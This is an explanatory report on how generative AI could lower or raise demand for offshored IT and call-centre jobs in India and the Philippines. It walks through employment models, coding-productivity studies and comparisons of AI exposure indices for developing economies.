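# AI, White-Collar Work and the Middle Class in Developing Economies

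## How did exported office work become a route into the middle class?

Since the 1990s, companies in rich countries have paid people in poorer countries to do a growing share of their office work, from testing software to answering customers' calls. India became the leading supplier of software work and the Philippines of call-centre work. In both countries, these jobs gave large numbers of young graduates a steady salary and a route into the middle class other than factory work. Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or speech on request, can now do much of the same work. What is at risk depends on what the jobs involve and why foreign clients paid for them.

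### The work and the words for it

Offshoring means moving work to another country, while outsourcing means handing it to an outside firm in any country. The two often go together, but not always. A software engineer at Samsung's research centre in Manila has an offshored job that isn't outsourced, because Samsung is the employer. A payroll clerk in Ohio who works for a bookkeeping company with local clients does outsourced work that stayed in the country. When a multinational runs its own office abroad for technical or professional work, the industry calls it a global capability centre.

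Business process outsourcing (BPO) means hiring an outside firm to run work such as customer support, payroll or claims handling. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Perlah, a call-centre worker in the Philippines who helps an American bank's customers open accounts and resolve card problems. A medical coder in Manila who turns an American hospital's patient charts into standard billing codes also works in BPO. IT services firms build, test and maintain software and computer systems for clients. For example, a tester in Bengaluru might check each new version of a British retailer's app before release. Filipinos usually group BPO and IT services together as IT-BPM, short for information technology and business process management.

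### Why the work moved

Indian wages were far below American ones long before programmers in Bengaluru wrote code for American banks, but companies lacked a cheap way to send the work back and forth. The economist Richard Baldwin, in a talk summarised by IMA India, describes globalisation as a series of "unbundlings", each of which followed a fall in the cost of transport or communication. Steam power let people consume goods made far away. In the 1990s, companies moved factories abroad. They later moved office work too, which let them combine rich-country technology with poor-country wages in services as well. Baldwin thinks the pandemic sped up the move of office work, though India and the Philippines had already been exporting it for decades.

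*Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, a World Bank case study (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), describes how smaller computers and faster internet connections steadily widened the range of services suppliers could deliver remotely. Once a company could transmit a call or a file across an ocean for almost nothing, wages made up most of the remaining cost of the job.

Many countries had low wages, but India and the Philippines also had English-speaking workers. India could offer a large pool of educated English speakers at salaries far below Western ones, according to Newsreel Asia's *AI Threat Looms Over India's IT Jobs Boom* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* report. For the Philippines, Bjurman Bergman and Wang add cultural familiarity with the United States, which matters when workers have to calm angry American customers.

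Philippine law helped as well. A 1991 act opened the way to full foreign ownership, and a 1995 act gave tax breaks to firms in special economic zones. By 2024 there were 427 registered zones, 71 percent of them IT parks and centres, according to AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia. The country's exports of digitally delivered services rose from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023. A drawback of the policy is that foreigners own most of the call-centre firms, so much of the profit leaves the country and head offices elsewhere make the big decisions.

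Both industries also depend heavily on the United States. Nearly three-quarters of the Philippine call centres' clients are there. The United States bought 52.9 percent of India's software services exports in 2024–25, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services Exports* (2025).

### Selling hours

Traditional IT services firms put a team on a client's project and billed for each hour each person worked. *India's Technology Services* (2026), a roadmap from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, describes the industry as moving from "billable hours" towards payment for results.

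A hypothetical example shows why the old model worked so well. An American insurer needs 100,000 hours of programming a year, and its own programmers cost it $80 an hour in total. An Indian supplier offers to do the work for $30 an hour, using 10 experienced engineers who each cost it $30 an hour and 40 recent graduates who each cost it $12. The insurer's annual bill drops from $8 million to $3 million. The supplier spends $1.56 million of that on the team and has $1.44 million left for sales, offices, training and profit.

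The supplier makes nothing on the experienced engineers and $18 on every hour a graduate works, so it wants as many graduates on the team as the client will tolerate. At a given hourly rate, it can double its sales only by roughly doubling its staff. This is why the big Indian firms ran mass recruitment drives at universities, and why an entry-level IT job became, in Newsreel Asia's words, "the standard path to financial stability" for many middle-class families.

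The model also depends on keeping the graduates in India, where they are cheap to employ. The Reserve Bank of India found that 90.7 percent of software services exports in 2024–25 came from off-site work and the rest from work at the client's site.

Real figures for the Philippines show a similar split between what the client pays and what the worker gets. In 2021 the sector took in 848 billion pesos and spent 374 billion, or 44 percent, on its workers, according to the Philippine Statistics Authority (2023). Average pay was about 440,000 pesos a year, or roughly $9,000 at that year's exchange rate, and revenue per worker was a little over twice that. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, clients paid around $10 for an hour of work, and the worker received about $4.50 of it.

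### How big the two sectors are

India's tech industry employed 5.95 million people in the financial year to March 2026, according to its trade association, Nasscom (Outlook Business, *Indian tech industry revenues to grow 6.1% to $315 bn in FY26*). That is about 1 percent of India's roughly 600 million workers.

The industry's revenue is proportionally much larger. Nasscom, in *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), estimated it at $315 billion for the same year, including $246 billion from exports. The total comprises $149 billion of IT services, $59 billion of business process work, $63 billion of engineering and research, and $44 billion of software products and hardware. The Reserve Bank of India's narrower figure, $204.7 billion for 2024–25, counts only exports of software and related services and leaves out what Indian firms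 sell through their foreign offices. BPO made up $55.8 billion of the Reserve Bank's figure.

Even the number of people who do this work in the Philippines is disputed. The World Bank gives a figure for business process outsourcing (BPO), while Bjurman Bergman and Wang use the count from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, the main industry body. A separate association of contact centres has its own count, which Newsbytes.PH (2026) reported. The government's statisticians survey businesses directly.

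| Source | Date | Workers | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 2026 report | about 1.3 million | "Business process outsourcing", not further defined |
| Bjurman Bergman and Wang | October 2024 | 1.82 million | All IT-BPM: call centres, back offices, health services, software, creative work |
| Newsbytes.PH | 2025 | 1.68 million | Contact centres and business process work only |
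| Philippine Statistics Authority | 2021 | 849,058 | IT-BPM establishments in selected industries |

The official count is less than half the main industry one, and growth cannot explain the gap because official employment rose by only 0.7 percent in 2022 (The Manila Times, 2025). Differences in definition probably explain more of it. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2019 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* covered only certain industries within information and communication and within administrative support, and the 2020 round counted only formal establishments. A bank's own back office in Manila may well be classified under finance instead. The industry's figures also have problems. The segments that Bjurman Bergman and Wang list add up to about 2.2 million people, well above the total of 1.82 million, so some workers must be counted twice, and a trade body has reason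 to prefer a large number.

By the end of 2025, the industry claimed 1.9 million jobs and $40 billion in exports, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). The sector provides just under 4 percent of Philippine jobs by the industry's count, though the share would be nearer 2 percent by the official count.

The industry's share of GDP is also easy to overstate. AMRO puts the Philippine sector's 2024 revenue at $38 billion, "equivalent to 8.2 percent of GDP". But GDP measures value added, which is revenue minus what firms spend on inputs from other firms, so the sector's true share is smaller. NITI Aayog's figure of "nearly 7 percent" for India also seems to be a ratio of revenue to GDP, since it sits beside revenue of $265 billion in an economy of just under $4 trillion. The Philippine "digital economy" came to 8.4 percent of GDP in 2023, but the Asian Productivity Organization's *AI in the Philippine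 Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (2025) warns that this category is broader than IT-BPM.

India and the Philippines export different services. Computer services, mostly IT services, make up about two-thirds of India's software services exports. In the Philippines, contact centres provide 89 percent of the sector's jobs. The Philippine jobs require less technical training, but firms accept only about 15 percent of applicants. Women hold about 54 percent of Philippine BPO jobs and about 34 percent of Indian IT jobs, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang.

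### Why countries with few factory jobs lean on services

People would worry less about a sector that employs 1 percent of Indians if India had plenty of other good jobs. In most countries that grew rich, factories provided those jobs. Farm workers moved into manufacturing, where output per worker was higher and rose quickly, and employment shifted towards services only later.

The economist Dani Rodrik argues in *Premature Deindustrialization* (2015) that this path has narrowed, based on data on 42 countries from around 1950 to the early 2010s. As a country's income grows, the share of its workers in manufacturing first rises and then falls. In the typical country, the share peaked at close to 20 percent, at an income of about $5,500 per person in 1990 dollars. But at the same income and population, the average country after 2000 had a manufacturing share 11.7 percentage points lower than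 in the 1950s. Rodrik calls this "premature deindustrialization" because countries are turning into service economies before they have properly industrialised.

Rodrik thinks technology explains most of the loss of factory jobs in rich countries. Factories became able to make more with fewer people, and demand did not grow fast enough to keep the workers on. This explanation works less well for a poor country, which sells too little to affect world prices, so better technology at home should let its factories expand. Rodrik therefore gives more weight to trade. When developing countries opened to trade, imports undercut the factories they had built behind tariffs. Falling world prices, caused by better technology in rich countries, then reduced what the surviving factories could earn.

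Rodrik found that Asia largely escaped the trend while Latin America suffered badly, which makes the argument harder to apply to India and the Philippines. India fits the argument better than Asia as a whole does. BRICS Business Magazine's *Postindustrial False Start* puts the start of India's deindustrialization at an income of $2,000 per person, against $9,000 to $11,000 for countries such as Britain and the United States. Rodrik also cites research by Amirapu and Subramanian that documents the pattern within Indian states.

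A later study of 51 economies from 1990 to 2018, *A manufacturing (re)naissance?*, found that manufacturing had recovered in several middle-income countries since the 2000s and was growing in many low-income ones. UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University institute behind the study, concluded that talk of permanent deindustrialization was premature. In sub-Saharan Africa, however, the new jobs seem to be mostly in unregistered firms, while Rodrik's hopes for manufacturing depend on formal factories, where productivity tends to catch up with that in rich countries. His argument is therefore stronger as an account of the decades up to about 2010 than as a forecast, but it does explain why governments looked for an alternative to manufacturing.

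The alternative is services-led growth, in which services rather than factories supply most of the better jobs and exports. *AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2024) calls India its "archetype". By the time the World Bank published *At Your Service?* (2021), half the workers in low- and middle-income countries had service jobs, but most of those jobs have little in common with programming. Nayyar, Hallward-Driemeier and Davies observe there that no single kind of service is likely to offer both fast productivity growth and large numbers of jobs for less-skilled workers. Factories once offered both. Software firms can match the productivity of foreign rivals but hire graduates, while street stalls employ almost anyone but sell about as much per worker as they did twenty years ago.

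Exported office work has been a good route into the middle class for people with a degree or fluent English. For everyone else it has been at most an indirect route, through what those people spend.

### What people fear

"Middle class" has no agreed income line. Here it means a household with earnings steady enough, and far enough above subsistence, to keep paying for things like decent housing and schooling through a bad month. Indian programmers are middle class in this sense, although they earn well above what most Indians do. "Hollowing out" describes a job market in which the share of middle-income jobs falls while the shares of lower- and higher-paid jobs grow. In India it might mean more low-paid work labelling data for AI systems, a few more highly paid AI engineers, and far fewer of the routine programming jobs in between.

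An American company hires people in Bengaluru or Manila because they cost less than people in Ohio. If an AI system can do the same task for less than the Indian or Filipino wage, the wage gap stops mattering, and the job disappears instead of moving to a third country. Junior graduates would probably be affected first, since they usually do the simplest tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, estimates that business process outsourcing has the highest proportion of jobs at risk of displacement of any Philippine sector. That is an estimate of what AI could do, not a count of jobs lost, and industry bodies in India and the Philippines still reported growing workforces in their latest annual figures. But if the jobs do go, and Rodrik is even half right, factories will not be hiring enough people to replace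 them.

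## How can AI lower or raise the demand for office workers?

An AI tool that lets call-centre workers answer more questions an hour could put some of them out of work. It could also make phone support so much cheaper that companies buy more of it and call centres hire more workers. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 economists about AI, all expected it to raise productivity, but they disagreed about jobs. Five expected a net loss, eight no change and two net growth, according to *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* by Chandar, who was one of the five. They can agree on productivity and disagree on jobs because higher output per worker reduces the labour needed for each sale but also helps companies sell more.

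### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats work as a set of tasks, each of which a company can give to a person or a machine. A bank's support agent, for example, looks up accounts, explains fees, writes notes after each call and decides who deserves a refund. AI may do one of these tasks well and another badly, so companies can often automate part of a job long before they can automate all of it.

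The displacement effect is the fall in labour demand when AI takes over tasks. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customer service agents, who spend ten minutes on each query, including two minutes writing notes. If AI writes the notes, the same queries take 20 percent fewer hours, and the bank could manage with 800 agents.

The productivity effect raises demand for workers. Each query now costs less, so the bank might offer phone support to customers who previously had only a web page, and agents would handle the eight minutes of each extra call that AI can't. The World Bank adds that lower prices raise people's real incomes, so they buy more of other things, which creates work in other industries. For exported services, much of that work may be abroad. If an American bank passes its savings on to its customers, they will probably spend most of the money in America.

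AI's effect on the demand for office workers depends heavily on how much money it saves. An AI system that writes notes for slightly less than a customer service agent's wage displaces as many hours of work as one that is nearly free. But it hardly lowers the price of handling a query, so it brings in little new business.

The reinstatement effect is the rise in labour demand when new tasks for people appear. For example, people have to write the help articles that an AI system draws on, check its answers and take over the calls it can't finish. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks like these always raise the demand for labour, but they may appear in another country, require different skills or come too slowly to make up for lost ones. Using American industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement,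 especially in manufacturing, combined with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Their data predate generative AI, so the findings are not a forecast for office work, but they are a reason to doubt that new tasks will automatically make up for lost ones.

### A simple rule for employment

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, expresses the displacement and productivity effects in a few lines of algebra. If labour is a supplier's only cost and competition forces it to pass every saving on to customers, the price of a resolved query is the hourly wage divided by the number of queries a worker resolves in an hour. If AI multiplies each worker's output by g, the price falls to 1/g of what it was.

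How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If e stays constant, dividing the price by g multiplies purchases by g^e. But each worker now produces g times as much, so the supplier divides the number of workers it needs by g:

new employment = old employment × g^e ÷ g = old employment × g^(e−1)

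Employment grows if e is above 1, shrinks if e is below 1 and stays the same if e is exactly 1.

If 1,000 support agents become 15 percent more productive, g is 1.15 and the price of a query falls by 13 percent. If e is 0.5, customers buy 7 percent more queries, and the supplier needs about 933 agents. If e is 1.5, customers buy 23 percent more, and the supplier needs about 1,072 agents. A 15 percent gain is modest. According to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), most studies of AI at work, including research on customer support, found gains of 15 to 50 percent. Most of those studies tested early tools. If output per agent doubled, the same two values of e would give 707 jobs or 1,414. A larger g makes the loss or gain bigger, but whether jobs are lost or gained depends only on e.

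### Which assumptions matter most

The rule's weakest assumptions are that customers get the whole saving and that labour is the only cost. The table shows how many of the 1,000 agents the supplier would still need under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Jobs if e = 0.5 | Jobs if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only cost, and customers get the whole saving | 933 | 1,072 |
| Labour is the only cost, and customers get half the saving | 899 | 962 |
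| Labour is 44 percent of the price, and customers get the whole saving | 896 | 950 |
| The supplier keeps the whole saving | 870 | 870 |

The Philippine sector spent 44 percent of its revenue on its workers in 2021. At that share, a 15 percent rise in output per worker lowers the price by less than 6 percent if the supplier's other costs per query stay the same. For all 1,000 agents to keep their jobs, e would have to be about 2.4. Some other costs, such as desks and supervisors, would fall with the number of agents, so the true threshold is probably lower. It is still well above 1, and it would rise again if the supplier also had to pay for the AI tool.

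Nobody knows the price elasticity of demand, e, for most office services. The economist Alex Imas wants a "Manhattan Project" to collect these figures across the economy, according to AllMind's *The one piece of data that could actually shed light on your job*. Without them, economists have to reason from industries with longer records.

Bessen's history of American manufacturing shows how much e can change over time. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, yet the mills hired more people because Americans bought a hundred times as much cloth. Cloth had been so expensive that every price cut brought in new buyers and new uses, such as curtains. Eventually people had most of the cloth they wanted, and further gains in productivity reduced employment. The number of production workers making broadwoven fabrics fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to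 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused part of the decline. Bessen's estimates of e fell from 2.13 to 0.02 for textiles and from 6.77 to 0.15 for cars, according to the research summaries at Empirical Economics of AI.

Software may be closer to early cotton, and customer support closer to late cotton. Many companies would build more software if programmers cost less, but few people would phone their bank more often just because each call cost the bank less. This is a guess based on how the two services work, and no one has measured it.

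Demand for one country's services responds more to price than worldwide demand for the same services. If only Philippine call centres used AI, they could cut their prices and take work from call centres in India or the United States. Employment in Philippine call centres could then rise even if the world bought no more phone support. This advantage would disappear once competitors adopted the same tools.

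### Why exported jobs could go before local ones

Bessen's equation describes technology that makes workers more productive. It does not cover AI that resolves a customer's query from start to finish, because the company then needs no worker for that query. The outcome then depends on whether the AI costs less than the worker, which can differ between two people who do identical work.

Suppose an AI system costs $1 for each query it resolves, and a support worker in Manila resolves six queries an hour. An American client that pays an offshore supplier $10 for that hour, or $1.67 a query, would save 67 cents a query by switching to AI. But a Philippine retailer that pays its own support worker $2 an hour, or 33 cents a query, would triple its cost per query by switching.

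At six queries an hour, the AI system is cheaper than any worker who costs the buyer more than $6 an hour. Exported jobs reach that threshold before local ones because the client pays more for them. American support workers cost even more, so on price alone AI would replace them first. But AI can probably take over work soonest when it is easy to write down as instructions, and American companies have already sent much of that work abroad.

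The supplier could in principle respond by cutting its rate to just under $6 an hour. If it pays its workers the Philippine average of about $4.50, that would leave less than $1.50 an hour for offices, managers and profit. It could instead run the AI system itself and keep a few workers for the queries that AI can't resolve, which would save the contract but not most of the jobs.

A price of $1 is realistic for simple queries. The American software company Intercom charges 99 cents each time its AI system, Fin, resolves a customer's problem, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. But the research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that the cost per resolved query will exceed $3 by 2030, more than many offshore workers cost. The firm expects data centres to become more expensive, AI vendors to stop subsidising their prices, and companies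 to use AI for more complicated problems.

If AI costs $3 a query, the offshore worker in the example is cheaper again. But complicated problems take people longer too. At $10 an hour, a query that takes a worker 20 minutes costs $3.33. Part of the higher price that Gartner forecasts would pay for AI to do harder work, so the forecast is less reassuring for offshore workers than it first looks.

Low wages also weaken the case for buying AI tools that assist workers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Labor Markets in Developing Countries* (Cruces, Amarante and Lotitto, 2024) points out that a basic licence for ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot costs around $20 to $30 per user per month, which is too much for many small firms in countries with large informal sectors. A $25 licence pays for itself if it saves 2.5 hours a month of work that costs $10 an hour, but at $2 an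 hour it has to save 12.5 hours. Local office workers may therefore keep their jobs longer but also wait longer for tools that could raise their output and pay.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Even if a country keeps its office jobs, they may pay less than they used to. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that how automation affects wages depends on whether it removes the easy parts of a job or the expert parts.

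Computers changed two American office jobs in opposite ways. Accounting clerks used to spend much of their time recording transactions and reconciling bank statements. When computers took over that work, the clerks were left with problems that require training and judgement. For inventory clerks, the routine calculations and checks were the skilled part of the job. Once computers did those, the clerks mostly counted, weighed and shelved stock.

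| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks and bookkeepers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. After adjusting for inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose as their numbers fell, while inventory clerks' pay fell as their numbers rose.

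Autor and Thompson argue that workers must be able to do every task in their job that machines don't do. When a machine takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify for the job, and competition among them holds down wages. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Thompson gave the example of taxi drivers, who once had to memorize a city's streets. With a GPS app, almost anyone who can drive can do the job. When a machine takes over the easy tasks instead, workers spend more of the day on expert work. Those who can do it produce and earn more, but fewer people qualify for the job.

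Autor and Thompson compared descriptions of the tasks in 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018. They estimated how much expertise each task needs from how rare the words in its description are and how closely those words belong to one field. Relative to other occupations, those that lost expert tasks tended to have falling wages and rising employment, while those that lost easy tasks tended to have rising wages and falling employment. The number of tasks mattered separately, since occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink.

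The number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because computers made each clerk so productive that companies needed fewer of them, which is what happens in Bessen's rule when e is below 1. Autor and Thompson assume in their model that e is above 1, but they acknowledge that this alternative is plausible. However, a fall in demand alone would normally lower wages, and the clerks' pay rose by 39 percent. That favours Autor and Thompson's account, unless the clerks who left were mainly the lower-paid ones.

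If AI wrote simple code and ran tests in Indian software firms, experienced engineers could spend more time on design and earn more, but graduates who start with that simple work would find it harder to get hired. Philippine call centres turn away most applicants because fluent English and skill with customers are scarce. If AI supplied the right answers and wording, firms could hire many of the people they now reject, or people in other countries, and pay less. The work would still take some judgement. Perlah, the call-centre worker in the World Bank's report, has to notice when her AI tool suggests a solution that doesn't fit the caller's problem.

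A growing workforce would not prove that call centres still offer a route into the middle class, because wages could fall even as employment grew.

### More code, but not much more software

These arguments all depend on how much more people produce with AI. Programming is a good place to measure this because developers leave a record of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

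The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, to coding agents, which carry out multi-step programming tasks with little human direction. Developers who used the full range of tools recorded 180 percent more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software.

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, test it and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means that the two mostly have to grow together. For example, if reviewers can check only ten changes a day, no more than ten can be released, even if an AI system writes a hundred.

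In the employment rule, g should therefore be the gain in finished work. If 1,000 programmers each wrote 180 percent more code and all of it reached customers, an e of 0.5 would leave work for about 598 of them. If a bottleneck limited the gain in finished work to 30 percent, there would be work for about 877. With an e of 1.5, the number of jobs would rise by about 673 without the bottleneck and about 140 with it.

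Cheaper software development has also not brought in more users so far. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that downloads and user reviews across the app stores in the study did not rise to match. The share of new iPhone apps that attracted fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from about 79 percent to 86 percent.

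The study gives reason to doubt that customers will want everything AI helps to produce, but it offers little evidence about demand for Indian exports. Many phone apps are free, so cheaper programming doesn't lower their price, and people have limited time to use them. India's IT firms mostly build and maintain systems for banks, insurers and retailers, and the study did not cover software that companies use internally.

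The figures for individual developers may also overstate the tools' effect, because developers may adopt AI just as they are about to get busier. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at developers who adopted tools without AI. One such tool had no lasting effect on coding activity, and another was followed by a rise of about 23 percent, far less than the rise after developers adopted coding agents. The 30 percent figure for releases, however, may already be out of date. The effect of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, rose sharply after the company released a better model in late 2025, and coding agents have begun to take on later stages of the work.

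According to Eastwood, Demirer advises companies to make programming teams smaller and put more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software. An American bank that followed this advice might need fewer people in Bengaluru to write code and more to test and maintain what AI writes. An Indian supplier that bills by the hour would lose revenue as soon as the bank cut the team, and would have to compete for the new work.

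## How many jobs in developing countries could generative AI do?

When it released its *World Development Report*, the World Bank (2026) estimated that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. AI could also make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in the poorer countries and 18.7 percent in the richer ones. Other estimates for developing countries range from 11 percent to more than two-thirds, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

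Nearly all these figures measure exposure, the degree to which AI could technically do or help with a job's tasks. Even a fully exposed job may survive as long as the worker costs less than the AI, so exposure is not a forecast of job loss.

### From a list of tasks to a score

To build an exposure index, researchers usually list the tasks in each occupation, score how well AI could do each task, combine the task scores into one score for the occupation, and weight each occupation by the number of people who work in it.

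Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) score abilities instead of tasks. They take the abilities that each American occupation requires, such as written comprehension or physical strength, and measure how far these overlap with ten applications of AI, such as image recognition. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025), in *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, rescaled the results to run from 0 to 100. Dancers score 0, roofers 10, bus drivers about 50, payroll clerks 95 and financial managers 100. A high score means that AI is good at the kind of thing the job requires, but it doesn't show whether AI would replace the worker or help.

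Eloundou and colleagues (2024) asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. People and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, rated tasks from the American government's database of occupations. Based on these ratings, about 19 percent of American workers could have at least half their tasks affected, as Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) note in *The Jagged Global Economy*.

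The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, built its 2025 index from Polish data because Poland keeps an unusually detailed list of the tasks in each occupation, 29,753 in all. The ILO and Poland's National Research Institute asked 1,640 workers to judge how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers trained a model on the corrected scores to predict scores for the remaining tasks. The file of scores that Murugan and colleagues used has 3,265 task entries, which cover 427 of the 436 occupations in the international classification.

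Each task gets a score between 0 and 1, and the ILO then looks at the average and spread of the scores for each occupation. Suppose a data-entry clerk has four tasks that score 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65, while a support agent has four that score 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. Both average 0.60, but the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, is about 0.04 for the clerk and 0.25 for the agent. AI could do all of the clerk's tasks about equally well, but it does two of the agent's tasks badly, so the company still needs a person in that job.

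The ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?* explains the four "gradients", which group exposed occupations by the average and spread of their task scores. In Gradient 4, which includes many clerical jobs, nearly every task scores high. Gradient 3 occupations also have a fairly high average, but their scores vary more from task to task. The average is moderate in Gradient 2 and low in Gradient 1, where AI could do a few tasks but the rest of the job depends on people. All other occupations count as minimally exposed or not exposed.

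Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, treat Gradients 3 and 4 as open to automation, where AI does tasks in place of a worker, and Gradients 1 and 2 as open to augmentation, where AI helps a worker do tasks faster or better. They cite American research by Hampole and colleagues, who found that demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose, but increased as exposure varied more across those tasks. This supports the ILO's use of both the average and the spread. The line between automation and augmentation still isn't sharp, since AI that only helps programmers can reduce the number a client needs if demand for software barely grows. The gradients also don't show whether AI takes the easy tasks or the expert ones, which matters for pay in Autor and Thompson's account.

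### One set of scores, three countries

The last step, weighting by employment, explains most of the difference between rich and poor countries. Murugan and colleagues multiply each occupation's exposure score by its share of a country's jobs and add up the results:

national exposure = sum of (share of jobs × exposure score)

The job shares in the table are theirs. The scores are invented, and each one is the same in all three countries.

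| Type of work | Invented score | United States | India | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and professional work | 0.40 | 61% | 14% | 5% |
| Farming | 0.15 | 0.4% | 35% | 73% |
| Everything else | 0.20 | 38.6% | 51% | 22% |
| **National exposure** | | **0.32** | **0.21** | **0.17** |

For India, the sum is 0.14 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.15 + 0.51 × 0.20, or 0.21. Even with three crude categories, the totals are close to those Murugan and colleagues calculated from the ILO's scores and 40 groups of occupations: 0.323 for the United States, 0.217 for India and 0.162 for Mozambique. The total for the Philippines, which has more office and sales work than India, is 0.252.

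To turn exposure scores into a share of jobs, researchers choose a cut-off and count the jobs above it, so an average of 0.21 does not mean that AI could do 21 percent of Indian jobs. If the cut-off in this example were 0.30, the exposed share would be 61 percent in the United States and 14 percent in India. India's exposure would then be less than a quarter of the American figure, although its average score is about two-thirds of the American average. The World Bank's gap of three to one and the narrower gap in *The Jagged Global Economy* can therefore both be right, even though both start from the ILO's scores.

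Across the 141 countries that Murugan and colleagues studied, the share of workers in white-collar jobs accounts for 91 percent of the variation in national exposure. When they replaced the ILO's scores with those of Eloundou and colleagues, the ranking of countries hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.993 (1 would mean identical rankings). This agreement is only limited evidence that the scores are accurate, because any index with high scores for office work and low scores for farming will rank the United States above India, even if its score for programmers is wrong.

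The indices disagree about programmers. Murugan and colleagues found that the scores differed most for a few occupations, including information technology professionals. This disagreement matters a great deal to India's tech industry but has little effect on the national total, because the industry employs only about 1 percent of the country's workers.

### How the World Bank reached its figures

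*Disruption without Dividend?* was a background study for the World Bank's report, according to the ILO. Gmyrek and colleagues applied the ILO's index to 135 countries, not including China, that have about two-thirds of the world's jobs. Where a country lacked detailed data on occupations, they used exposure scores from a similar country that had it. They classed about 8 percent of jobs as open to automation and about 17 percent as open to augmentation.

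The share of jobs open to automation differs much more between rich and poor countries than the share open to augmentation. Clerks make up much of the group open to automation, and poor countries have few of them, so in low-income countries, the poorest of the World Bank's four income groups, less than 3 percent of workers have such jobs. The share open to augmentation varies less because it includes shop assistants, drivers and managers, who are common in every country.

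If India matched the 4.5 percent average for low- and middle-income countries, about 27 million of its roughly 600 million workers would have jobs open to automation, more than four times the number in its tech industry. College graduates face nearly as much exposure in low-income countries as in high-income ones, and women face more than men in most countries. The ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* reports that the 2025 revision raised the estimated exposure of some highly digital jobs in software, media and finance. Clerical jobs remain the most exposed, and together with these digital jobs they account for most of what India and the Philippines sell abroad.

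### Why an old estimate put India at 69 percent

In 2016 the World Bank estimated that 69 percent of Indian jobs could be automated. It based this figure on work by Frey and Osborne, who had estimated the likelihood that computers or computer-controlled machines could take over each American occupation. They put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk.

By that measure India was more at risk than the United States, the reverse of the ranking for generative AI. Frey and Osborne's method assigned a high risk to many jobs in farming, factories and shops, which machines might do but a chatbot can't. It also treated each occupation as a single unit, so if farm labourers were at high risk, every farm labourer in India counted as at risk. The World Bank pointed out at the time that low wages and slow adoption would soften the effect.

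The 69 percent and 4.5 percent figures cover different technologies and different jobs, so the lower number is not evidence that the danger has shrunk or that AI has turned out weaker than people expected.

Later estimates also differ in what they count. Demombynes and colleagues applied Felten's index to labour surveys from 25 countries with 3.5 billion people, and found high exposure for 12 percent of workers in low-income countries and 15 percent in lower-middle-income ones. They divided exposure levels by quartile, so "high" describes a job's rank, not how much of it AI could do. A 2024 International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Cazzaniga and colleagues estimated much higher totals. Its definition of exposure covers AI in general and includes jobs in which AI would mainly help the worker.

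| Estimate | What counts | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, 2016 | Occupations that computers or machines could probably take over | 69% in India |
| IMF, 2024 | Occupations exposed to any kind of AI | 26% in low-income countries, 40% in emerging markets, 60% in advanced economies |
| Demombynes and colleagues, 2025 | Occupations in the top band of Felten's index | 12% in low-income countries, 15% in lower-middle-income countries |
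| ILO, 2025 | Occupations in any of the four gradients | 11% in low-income countries, 34% in high-income countries |
| World Bank, 2026 | Jobs at risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries, 14.2% in high-income countries |
| World Bank, 2026 | Jobs in which AI could raise productivity | 16.2% in low- and middle-income countries, 18.7% in high-income countries |

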